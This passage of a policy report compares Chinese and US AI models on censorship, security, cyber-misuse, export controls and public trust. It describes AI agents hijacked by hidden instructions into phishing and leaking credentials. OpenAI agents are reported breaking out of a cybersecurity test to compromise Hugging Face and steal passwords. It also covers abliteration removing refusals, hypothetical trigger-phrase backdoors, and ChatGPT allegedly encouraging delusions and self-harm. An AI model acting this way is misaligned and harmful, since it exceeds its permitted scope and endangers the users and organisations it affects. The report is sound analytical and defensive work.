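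Counting refusals gives a different result. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek refused about 31% of prompts on sensitive Chinese topics in both languages, while GPT-5 refused 0.4%. Liu and colleagues' findings may explain the difference. The Chinese models deflected in 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English, by heavily qualifying the answer or referring the user to official channels. A Chinese speaker is therefore more likely to get a bland reply and not realise that anything is missing.

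Censorship affects some users more than others. A history teacher will run into it, as will many of the Chinese speakers in Malaysia or Canada who use these apps for news, but a farmer asking about coffee rust probably never will.

### What survives a download

Chinese companies censor in two places. One is a filter on the company's service, which checks text going in or out. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes sending 646 sensitive topics to DeepSeek's API, which sometimes returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". Alibaba's service blocks some requests similarly. These filters run on the companies' servers, so they are not included when someone downloads the weights.

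Censorship is also built into the weights themselves, so it remains in downloaded copies. *R1dacted* (2025) documents this in DeepSeek's R1, but Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the same study's 10,030 prompts, and most of those 13 were about the 1989 Tiananmen killings. Counting refusals can understate censorship, though. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), a Chinese model answered a question about Uyghur traditions by saying that the government had always been committed to protecting them.

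*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that R1 skipped its usual written reasoning in almost every refusal. It also found that a version of R1 built on Meta's Llama refused to discuss subjects that Llama itself would discuss, such as the Chinese political system, so DeepSeek's own training must have added the refusals.

What training has added, further work can weaken. While a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers compare the activations for prompts that the model refuses with those for prompts that it answers, and the difference gives a direction, v, that tracks refusal. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) describes changing the activations as the model runs:

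new activation = old activation − its component along v + λv

A negative λ makes the model refuse less, and a positive λ makes it refuse more. A developer can also permanently remove the refusal direction from the weights, a technique called abliteration, and then lightly retrain the model to repair any damage. Another approach is to train the model on honest answers about unrelated subjects.

None of these methods can restore facts the model never learned, and Pan and Xu note that decades of censorship have left gaps in the Chinese text available for training. The fixes also don't always last. Perplexity, a US search company, retrained R1 to answer political questions, but *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* found that refusals came back in a compressed copy of the new model.

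Open release therefore reduces a drawback of a model's country of origin. Outsiders such as universities can retrain an open Qwen model, but not Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max. However, most users will run a model without changing it, and few will check it. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China warn that developers can adapt and rename a Chinese model, so that users of the resulting product don't know where the model came from.

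### Slant in US models

No US law requires labs to make their models uphold particular political views, but American models still have political leanings. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites three studies that found language models aligned with liberal values, including one that described ChatGPT as left-libertarian. The lean probably comes from training text and from the labs' choices about what counts as harmful, so it affects open and closed models alike. It disadvantages conservative users, but it seems less harmful than censorship, because users can dispute a slanted answer about taxes, which they can't do when a model won't answer a question about Tiananmen.

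Chinese state influence also reaches American models. Osmonbekov's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Liu and colleagues cite research that found state-controlled media in training data and showed that such text shifts a model's answers. An American model gives a Chinese speaker considerable but incomplete protection from this influence.

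### Whose values the models express

In December 2025, Haslett and colleagues used ten Chinese and ten US models to test whether Chinese models share Chinese people's moral views, as China's rules might lead one to expect. They gave each model two questionnaires that researchers had already given to thousands of people. The first has 36 statements about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority. The second is the World Values Survey, from which they took 19 questions about whether acts such as divorce or the death penalty can be justified. Each model answered 20 times under each set of conditions.

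They then compared every model with every person. First they rescaled each set of answers to have an average of zero, so that someone who gives high marks to everything doesn't look different for that reason alone. Then they calculated the cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

Here aᵢ is the model's rescaled answer to question i and bᵢ is the person's. The result is 1 if their answers are in the same proportions and 0 if they are unrelated.

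All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, their similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher. For models made in China, that gap was only 0.03 smaller, or about a tenth. Asking in Chinese or telling the model that it was Chinese also narrowed the gap slightly. Like Americans, the models rated homosexuality and casual sex as easier to justify, and corporal punishment as harder to justify, than Chinese respondents did.

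Haslett and colleagues can only guess at the reasons. About half the text on the web is in English, and some Chinese labs may have trained on the outputs of American models. Labs everywhere also train models to be harmless, and harmlessness resembles care, a value that Americans rated highly and Chinese respondents rated as average.

The first questionnaire does not distinguish Chinese and American respondents well. Even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people, although the models leaned towards Americans much more strongly. More importantly, the study left out questions about political regimes because the survey has no Chinese answers to them. Its findings therefore don't conflict with the censorship tests, since a Chinese model can answer questions about divorce much as Americans do and still follow the official line on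 Taiwan.

A Chinese model is therefore unlikely to spread Chinese social values in Kenya or Brazil, and may instead spread American ones, as ChatGPT would. Users who share neither set of values have the same problem with either country's models, but they can at least retrain a model whose weights are open.

### Who receives the data

Governments have usually banned DeepSeek over fears about data, but whether data goes to China depends on who runs the model.

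| Way of using DeepSeek | Who receives the user's text | DeepSeek's service filter | Censorship in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app or API | DeepSeek, in China | Applies | Remains |
| The same weights on a US or European host | The host | Does not apply | Remains |
| The same weights on the user's own server | Nobody else | Does not apply | Remains unless someone retrains the model |

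The privacy risk in the first row arises because Chinese authorities can put pressure on a Chinese company, so a closed Chinese service would carry the same risk. Open weights let users avoid this risk. They also protect people outside the United States from American companies and courts, which a Kenyan clinic may care about just as much.

A self-hosted model can still have hidden behaviour. The House committees warn that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. In principle, a Chinese or American developer could train a model to write insecure code when a prompt contains a particular phrase, and this would be very hard to find among trillions of weights. The developer's country matters because it determines which government could order the developer to do this.

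### Agents that obey the wrong person

A more practical security problem is that a model working as an agent with access to someone's email or files can be hijacked. An attacker hides an instruction in a message, and the agent reads it and follows it. In 2025, CAISI tested this in a simulated office. NIST reports that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those on US frontier models to follow the malicious instructions. Some sent phishing emails or passed on login details.

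Newer Chinese models do better. In July 2026, CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on Zhipu's GLM-5.2, and none of them worked. CAISI then used a program that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 took longer to break than the other open models but not as long as the closed US ones.

Part of that remaining gap comes from openness. CAISI tested the closed models with the filters their customers get, but ran GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers without such filters. Any downloaded model, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, comes without its developer's service filters, so the user has to supply protection. This matters more for an agent in a clinic, which could send out patients' records if hijacked, than for a farm-advice bot, which might give one farmer a silly answer.

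### Help for attackers

A closed lab can prevent misuse by training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and closing accounts. Only the trained refusals come with a downloaded model, and users can remove them. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* notes that, inside the model, refusals on political subjects resemble refusals of harmful requests, so abliteration, a technique for removing refusals, works on both. The same technique can therefore get a model to answer questions about Tiananmen or to write malware. The House committees put the cost of stripping a strong open model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing.

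Attackers may not need to remove Kimi K3's safeguards, which did not stop it from trying to write working exploits or carry out attacks in tests by UK AISI and CAISI. However, it was much less capable than the best US models. It scored 32% on the Chrome tasks, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but the leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On the simulated company network, where the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts, while the two best US models did so six and seven times. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real attacks would be harder.

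One success in ten is more worrying than it sounds when nobody can close the attacker's account. If each attempt really has a 10% chance, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. (The true rate is very uncertain after only ten tries.)

CAISI tested the US models without the filters that customers get, as it did in its other ability tests. Kimi K3 may therefore be more useful to a criminal than a stronger US model whose filters block most of the work.

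Zhipu's GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap soon afterwards. The company announced it in August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found that it could build complete exploits by itself, as Claude Mythos Preview could. In their tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but never got past Claude's.

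Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor that gains if people think open models are dangerous. But CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Irregular, a security research firm, found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, though it was behind the leading models (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)).

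The misuse risk comes from both the models' openness and their developers' choices. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it after release. AISI calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", in a warning quoted by The Decoder. An equally capable American open model would carry the same risk. But developers choose how strong the safeguards are at release. Chinese labs can train a model to refuse to help with a lawful petition, so they could probably train it to refuse more requests for exploits. The Chinese government audits refusals of petitions more visibly than refusals of exploit requests.

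There is some evidence of real harm. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial firms. The House committees, citing public reports, say the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The case shows that criminals use these models, but it is weak evidence of how much the models help them, because nobody knows how the attacker would have fared with another open model or a conventional tool.

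### Help for defenders

Defenders can use the same weights. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff had more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyse. They first tried leading US models through commercial APIs, but according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish people studying an attack from people carrying one out. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. This also meant they didn't have to send the stolen passwords in the logs to an outside provider.

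AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports fears that strict American safeguards will push security customers towards Chinese suppliers. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other companies to set up and test a capable model on their own machines before they need it.

A closed lab can help defenders by choosing who gets access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations months before GLM-5.3 appeared, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Open release can't give defenders this head start, because attackers get the weights on the same day. The drawback is that Anthropic chose which defenders got access. A hospital in Lagos that wasn't selected can still download GLM-5.3 and, if it has the staff and hardware, look for vulnerabilities in its own systems.

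### Harms from closed US services

Five days after Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, OpenAI admitted that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one, were responsible, according to Sherman (2026) in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*. The models uploaded a malicious dataset and exploited flaws in how Hugging Face processed it to run their own code. They then collected passwords and moved through the company's internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models that the public downloads.

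The agents were taking a cybersecurity test at the time. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

Keeping weights secret did not prevent this, because the danger came from how OpenAI tested its own models. A Chinese lab that tests strong agents carelessly could cause the same kind of damage. The risk grows with a model's ability, so for now it is greatest at the labs with the strongest models, which are American and mostly closed.

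Other harms arise in ordinary conversations. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. More than a dozen private suits make similar claims. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states. No court has yet established how often such conversations happen or what part ChatGPT played.

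The lack of similar suits against Chinese companies is poor evidence that their assistants are safer. ChatGPT has far more users in the United States, and DeepSeek is harder to sue there. Any chatbot that talks to lonely or ill people for hours could do this kind of harm, whichever country it comes from.

Whether a model is open affects what can be done after someone is harmed. OpenAI holds records of the conversations, can change ChatGPT for everyone at once, and has money to pay damages if a court orders it to. If a teenager comes to harm while using an open model that a stranger has adapted and put in an app, the family may struggle to find out which model it was, let alone whom to hold responsible.

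## Whether free access will last

A charity that has downloaded DeepSeek's weights can keep using them indefinitely. Whether it can download a better model next year depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish weights and on the Chinese and US governments allowing it. Publishing weights lets other companies sell the same model, so the labs' reasons for publishing are the best guide to whether they will continue.

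### Why Chinese labs publish their weights

A lab that is short of chips loses little by publishing. Suppose it can answer 100 million questions a day and customers want to ask 150 million. If it publishes the weights and other hosts take the extra 50 million, it loses no sales. If it later gets enough chips to answer all 150 million, the same release costs it a third of its business:

sales lost = questions that go to other hosts − questions the lab could not have answered

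In July 2026 Moonshot was short of chips and turned away new subscribers to Kimi K3 a week before it published the weights. Other Chinese labs are probably short of chips too. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI facilities in 2025. Estimates for China range from under $40 billion to $98 billion, so the four US companies spent roughly four to nine times as much.

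Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the attention DeepSeek received showed Chinese startups that the reputation gained from an open release could help them attract investors and staff. Alibaba has another incentive, since people who build on Qwen might also buy its cloud services. DeepSeek and Moonshot have no cloud business of that size, so a free model brings them less indirect revenue.

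Labs can also learn from what other people do with their weights. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, compared official releases with versions that outside developers had trained further. In every size class, the best of these adaptations repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests, and the advantage was largest for small models. Some of that advantage is probably luck, because developers have published more than 100,000 adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models and the top scorer among so many will look better than it is, especially on tests whose questions are public. Alibaba can study the successful adaptations, but its rivals can too.

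Luong describes two loops that give the Chinese state its own reasons to encourage all this. In the digital loop, cheap open models attract users, whose work helps labs improve the models, which attracts more users. In the physical loop, Chinese factories, logistics networks and robot makers use the models and collect data that can't be copied from the web, which companies use to build better systems. The government encourages this by letting firms count data as an asset on their balance sheets.

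The physical loop explains why officials like open models, but it is a weaker explanation of why a company publishes one, because a factory that runs Qwen on its own machines sends no data to Alibaba. Much of the state's help would also be just as useful to a closed lab. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, for example, have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by up to half, whatever models the providers run. Luong does not settle whether China chose openness or a lack of chips forced China into it.

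### Whether US chip controls caused the openness

Jin and colleagues looked for an answer on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A developer who wants to build on someone's project there makes a copy, called a fork. The team counted forks of language-model projects around major US policy announcements. Weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for projects linked to China and by 0.012 for projects linked to the United States:

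extra rise = 0.143 − 0.012 = 0.131 forks per project per week

That is about one extra fork per project every eight weeks. The difference was largest around the controls on advanced chips. After the controls of October 2022, Chinese researchers also shifted towards topics such as compressing models and running them efficiently, as one would expect if they couldn't get enough chips.

Subtracting the US figure removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a popular new tool. It doesn't remove influences that were stronger in China, like the rush to catch up with ChatGPT after OpenAI launched it at the end of November 2022. That rush would have increased forks even without the controls, so Jin and colleagues describe an association and don't say that the controls caused the rise. Forks also record what developers copied, which is only indirect evidence of why a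 lab decided to publish.

The timing of the labs' decisions suggests that chip controls were only part of the reason they opened their models. Baidu kept its models closed through more than two years of tightening chip rules, then opened them in June 2025, five months after the success of DeepSeek's R1. Jin and colleagues note that both governments had policies favouring open-source AI before the controls became severe.

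Another explanation is that companies publish weights when they are behind. Meta and Mistral had no trouble with US export controls, and both published strong models while trailing OpenAI. Luong mentions reports from late 2025 that Meta might not publish the weights of its next flagship model. A trailing company gains attention by publishing and has few customers to lose, while a leader would be giving away something people will pay a lot for. If this is right, Chinese labs would start to close their best models as they caught up with the United States, even if the chip controls did not change.

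The accounts overlap, because a shortage of chips is one reason Chinese labs are behind. But they lead to different forecasts for a lab that catches up while still short of chips, which was roughly Moonshot's position for a few days in October 2026. Moonshot did publish the weights of K3.1 Pro, which is one case in favour of the chip explanation, though it had already promised them and would have looked bad if it had kept them.

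### Beijing wants openness and control

At the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called on his audience to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Many people abroad took this as a promise that free Chinese models would continue.

Webster thinks they read too much into it. The Chinese phrase dates from the government's 2017 AI plan, before modern language models existed, when it meant sharing technology in general. Xi's next point in the speech was about awareness of risk and keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster thinks officials had not decided how to balance sharing with security.

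There was already a sign of this in July. Chinese authorities had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether to restrict foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story. Kimi K3 was released ten days after Xi's speech. The government could have stopped the release but didn't, so it presumably found the risk acceptable.

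Webster doubts that officials will change their minds out of fear of dissidents using an uncensored model, a reason foreign observers often suggest. Webster points out that people in China have to identify themselves to get online, the main platforms are under close surveillance, and the hardware to run the strongest models at full capacity can cost millions of dollars. A model that helped hackers attack Chinese networks seems more likely to change officials' minds. The export rules that two Chinese ministries proposed in October fit that guess well, since they would ban the export of AI technology for producing malicious code.

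### The draft export controls of 16 October

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 more. The commerce ministry's official notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (MOFCOM, 2026), lists 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The ministries would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict exports of the other 26, Xinhua reports.

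The AI technologies that would be banned from export include programs that use AI to generate and mutate malicious code. Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) also lists high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. The ministries would also ban the export of large models trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from a state-run newspaper, translates "core data" as "national key sensitive data". These bans are unlikely to affect a foreign clinic or school unless officials apply the malicious-code ban to general models.

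The restrictions on large models are more relevant to ordinary users. A model would need a licence if it met any one of these conditions, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which goes through the annex to the draft item by item:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations when the company exports it.

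Few Chinese models are likely to meet the training condition. A common rule of thumb for the main stage of training is:

operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens of training text

Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token. Training a model like that on the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba used for Qwen3 would take 6 × 32 billion × 36 trillion, or about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 7% of the 10²⁶ limit. Later training adds more, but this mixture-of-experts design keeps Chinese models well below the limit. Luong estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train and that Grok 4, from the US company xAI, took 5 × 10²⁶.

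The size condition is much easier to meet. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion, both meet it, but DeepSeek's V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion, does not. A lab could avoid the paperwork by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters.

Whether a model meets the ranking condition depends on its competitors. K3.1 Pro was second on the Artificial Analysis index in late October, so it would have counted as world-leading. By 8 December, US labs held the top ten places on that index, and no Chinese model would have met the condition by that measure. Officials could reach a different answer if they used another evaluation, such as Arena.

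A licence requirement affects only some ways of supplying a model. The table shows how the draft would treat a model that meets one of the three conditions.

| How people abroad get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Weights that the developer has already published | Outside the controls |
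| Newly published weights | Automatic licence |
| Chinese company runs the model in its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Chinese company installs the model on a foreign customer's machines | Licence needed |

Suppose a hospital in Nairobi wants to run the closed Qwen4-Max on its own servers, so that patients' records never leave the building. Under the draft, Alibaba would have to apply for a licence to install it, because Qwen4-Max has about 2.4 trillion parameters. If the hospital sent its records to Alibaba's API instead, nobody would need permission. The draft therefore favours the arrangement that is worse for patients' privacy.

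The Chinese draft is also nearly the reverse of the US order on Claude Fable 5 in June, which treated access to a hosted model as an export. The draft would require a licence to transfer the model itself, but not to provide hosted access. AsiaOne's report suggests this would let companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while giving the government more oversight.

China's export controls would restrict open releases only lightly. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) stresses that they would not cover models already published, so people who have downloaded Kimi K3 would be unaffected. For future releases, the commerce ministry's spokesperson said that companies would get licences almost as soon as they applied. The ministry also says it will remove technologies from the catalogue as they become outdated, so the limits could loosen for models that are ordinary by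 later standards.

Even if licences were automatic, the ministry would learn of each large release in advance, and it could later make the procedure slower or stricter without a new law. The ministry also can't license a prohibited technology. This could matter for models like Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which can build complete exploits by itself. The draft restricts AI that helps find vulnerabilities and prohibits AI that generates and mutates malicious code, but the same general model may be able to do both. If officials decided that a future GLM was prohibited, Zhipu could not publish it.

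One part of the plan took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list, including by licensing it for use abroad, but they don't have to ask permission. This requirement didn't stop large open releases in its first weeks. On 23 October, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of some of its models. By 5 November, Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3 that is far above the size limit.

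The public could comment until 15 November. Registration remains compulsory until a final catalogue takes effect. The catalogue's wording on automatic licences is the most relevant part for foreign users of open models.

### Why some top models are now closed

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without weights on 16 November, the day after the consultation ended. The proposed controls may not be the reason. Alibaba had kept its "Max" models closed before anyone proposed these controls, with Qwen3.8-Max the exception, and Moonshot published a larger model under the same registration rule. The controls could still have played a part, since Qwen4-Max is above the size limit and Alibaba can sell it through an API without a licence.

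Alibaba's cloud business is a better explanation. Alibaba has more capacity to serve customers than a startup does, so it loses more sales by publishing a flagship model. Moonshot and Zhipu, which have less capacity, have kept publishing theirs. Three companies are too few to prove the point, and Huxiu reports a general chip shortage in China, which suggests that even Alibaba can't serve everyone.

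DeepSeek's intentions are harder to judge. Its rules of 3 December make releasing a model's weights a separate decision from launching the hosted version. DeepSeek might have separated the two because it expects to need a licence for weights but not for its API, or because it wants to earn money from a model for a few months before giving it away. The rules do not require it to close any of its models.

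Free access to small models is much more secure. On the day it closed the large Qwen4 model, Alibaba promised to open smaller ones, which would be below the size limit. Small models attract developers without taking many customers from the flagship, so Alibaba has good commercial reasons to keep publishing them. A farmer who runs a model of a few billion weights on a phone therefore has less to fear from these changes than a university that wants the largest model available.

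### What US policy can change

The US government can't delete published weights, but it can affect how good future models are by controlling chip exports. It tightened those controls in 2023 and 2024. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed for China to comply with earlier rules. Jin and colleagues report that Nvidia had to write off billions of dollars of inventory when the government began to require licences for the H20, a later chip for the Chinese market.

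Tighter chip controls make it harder for Chinese labs to train strong models, but they also leave the labs less able to serve customers themselves, so the labs lose less by publishing the weights. Looser controls would probably lead to better Chinese models, with a smaller share of them free. Luong adds that controls on training chips have little effect on the physical loop, because a factory needs far less computing power to run a finished model than a lab needs to train one.

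US labs also accuse Chinese labs of distilling their models without permission, that is, training on answers from systems such as Claude. Labs in both countries use distillation, so the dispute is about consent and how much of the Chinese labs' progress comes from distillation.

Price would not deter a lab from doing this. A question and answer of the farm service's length cost 3.2 cents on Claude Fable 5.2, so ten million would cost $320,000 at list price, a small sum for a company that trains models with trillions of weights. US labs have to rely instead on refusing customers and spotting suspicious accounts. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers is one such refusal, and it also hurts people who have nothing to do with distillation.

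If such measures work, Chinese labs will lose a cheap source of training material, and the free models that depend on it will improve more slowly. No one knows how much more slowly, because a lab that distilled a rival's model has little reason to publish the details.

Some American companies want Washington to support open models. In a letter in the summer of 2026, Nvidia and other technology companies argued that US leadership in AI will depend partly on open models that many developers adopt, not only on the best models and chips. Nvidia has an interest in this because people who run open models need chips. The US Department of Energy is also interested in open models for research and has started a Genesis Open Models Initiative.

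Commercial interest is a reason to expect American open models to last. Nvidia earns money when people run Nemotron, and Amazon earns money when they run Ergo in its cloud, so their free models help sell their other products. OpenAI sells models, so it has less to gain from giving them away. Chinese competition was part of its motive for publishing gpt-oss. If Chinese labs stopped publishing open models, OpenAI would have less reason to release a successor, just when users would need one most.

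### Signs to watch

A user doesn't need inside knowledge to notice that free access is shrinking. These signs are public, and most would appear months before the user was affected:

- The wait between a model's launch on an API and the release of its weights gets longer. For K3.1 Pro it was less than two weeks.
- Labs publish small models on time but stop publishing flagships. One closed Qwen model means little, but closed flagships from Moonshot and Zhipu as well would mean a lot.
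- Licences acquire new conditions, as Moonshot's did between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3.
- China's final catalogue drops the automatic licence for open releases, or companies start to report long waits for one.
- Chinese labs get enough chips to serve everyone who wants to pay. This would be good news for their customers and bad news for people who rely on the weights.

A price rise on a lab's own API is a poor sign that free access is ending, because other hosts can keep selling the same model for less.

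### What users would lose

If Chinese labs published nothing more, existing copies of their models would keep working but fall behind newer models. CAISI's scores give a rough idea of how quickly. US models gained about 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that rate they would gain 690 points in a year, which multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 53. If the free model and the best US model each solved a task half the time, the best US model a year later would solve it about 98% of the time.

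The free model would still succeed half the time. A farm-advice service that works well today would work just as well in a year if the charity kept its crop manuals current. The loss would fall on people who need more than today's models can do, such as a hospital waiting for a model good enough to read scans on its own servers, or a security team facing attackers with newer tools.

Users of a closed US service face a different risk because they have no old copy to fall back on if they are cut off, as Fable's customers found in June. Users of a Chinese company's API have no copy either, and either Beijing or their own government could end the service. The October draft exempts APIs, which makes a cutoff by Beijing less likely for now, but a later revision could remove the exemption.

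Developers have already changed suppliers once, from Meta's Llama to Qwen. The change was easy because Qwen was available and because the developers' own data worked with either model, as Sunbird's did with Qwen and Gemma. An organisation that keeps its training examples and a set of real questions with checked answers can, with some retraining, move to whichever open model from either country is best at the time.

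## What people in different countries think of US and Chinese AI

An organisation that can switch from one country's AI model to another's still needs its patients, pupils or customers to accept the change. Pollsters have asked people which country is ahead in AI, whether they trust US or Chinese AI, and which government they trust to regulate it. The answers often conflict, even within one country. More Germans say China is ahead than say the United States is, but more of them trust the United States than China to regulate AI, and more than twice as many trust the European Union as trust either country.

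### Which country is ahead

Public First, a London research consultancy, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries and published the results in June 2026. According to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, the poll covered eight advanced economies (Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States) and seven emerging ones (Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam). It did not include China.

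*People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026), published by Politico, reported that the United States came out ahead only in Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States itself. In the other 11 of the 15 countries, more people named China.

The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* went further, reporting that "a clear majority" named China in each of those 11 countries. According to the figures in Wilkins's *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI*, that is wrong for at least four of them.

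| Country | US is ahead | China is ahead | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 51% | 24% | 25% |
| Mexico | 36% | 49% | 15% |
| Canada | 27% | 40% | 33% |
| France | 27% | 40% | 33% |
| United Kingdom | 26% | 44% | 30% |

China had the largest share in Mexico, Canada, France and the United Kingdom, but not a majority in any of them. It may have had a majority in some of the other seven countries.

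Wilkins also wrongly describes nearly half of the American respondents as "down on" their own country's AI, when half of that group answered "don't know".

A few weeks later, Americans gave nearly the opposite answer in a survey by Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that, of 3,488 adults surveyed from 22 to 28 June, 36% called China more advanced in developing AI and 12% chose the United States. Another 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% weren't sure.

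Pew offered "about equally advanced" as an answer, while Public First's reported figures for Americans leave no room for one. That can't explain the whole difference, because an extra option can only draw people away from the other answers, and the share naming China was higher in Pew's survey (36%) than in Public First's (24%). The mix of people surveyed can't easily explain it either. In Pew's survey, China led among men and women, Republicans and Democrats, and people who do and don't use chatbots, so reweighting those groups wouldn't put the United States ahead.

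The remaining possible explanations for the difference are the exact wording, the questions that came before, and differences between the people each firm recruits. Pew's result deserves more weight because Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses. But a difference this large suggests that many Americans have no firm view and pick an answer on the spot.

Gallup instead asked Americans about the future. In 2025, 15% were confident that their country would have the most advanced AI in ten years, according to Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025). Someone could think that the United States leads now and still doubt that it will in 2035, so this figure doesn't show which of the other two polls is right.

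Testers estimated that the best Chinese models were several months behind the best US ones in the first half of 2026. If "ahead" means having the most capable model, most people who named China were mistaken. They may have meant something else, such as price or how much AI a country puts into its factories and phones, but the published answers don't show which.

### Whose AI people trust

Public First also asked whose models people trust, and summarised the answers as net trust:

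net trust = share who trust − share who distrust

Japanese AI models ranked first for trust with a score of +22, US models second with +16, and Chinese models tenth with −8, according to Flanders-China's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*. People trusted models from their own country most.

A net trust score doesn't show how many people hold an opinion. China's score of −8 could mean that 10% trusted its models and 18% distrusted them, or that 40% trusted them and 48% distrusted them. The second case seems closer to the truth, since The Next Web reports that China drew both strong trust and strong distrust. Among non-Americans, 19% said they distrusted US models. If the US score of +16 describes roughly the same people, about 35% trusted US models and nearly half gave neither answer.

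Japan ranked first, but few people outside Japan are likely to have used a Japanese language model, so many respondents were probably rating the country rather than its software.

Distrust also had little effect on behaviour. Most people who said they distrusted US models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway, so the poll is a poor predictor of which apps people will refuse.

The Next Web reported that over 75% of people polled thought it important that their data not go abroad. For most of the world, using a foreign app doesn't meet that condition, but running a model on a local server does. A useful follow-up poll would ask whether people would accept a Chinese model running on their own hospital's machines. Those who distrust Chinese AI because of where their data goes might accept it, even if those who fear propaganda or hidden behaviour would not. Specifying where the model runs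 could change many answers, since Korean firms worried more about data leaks than about the quality of Chinese models.

### Which government people trust to regulate AI

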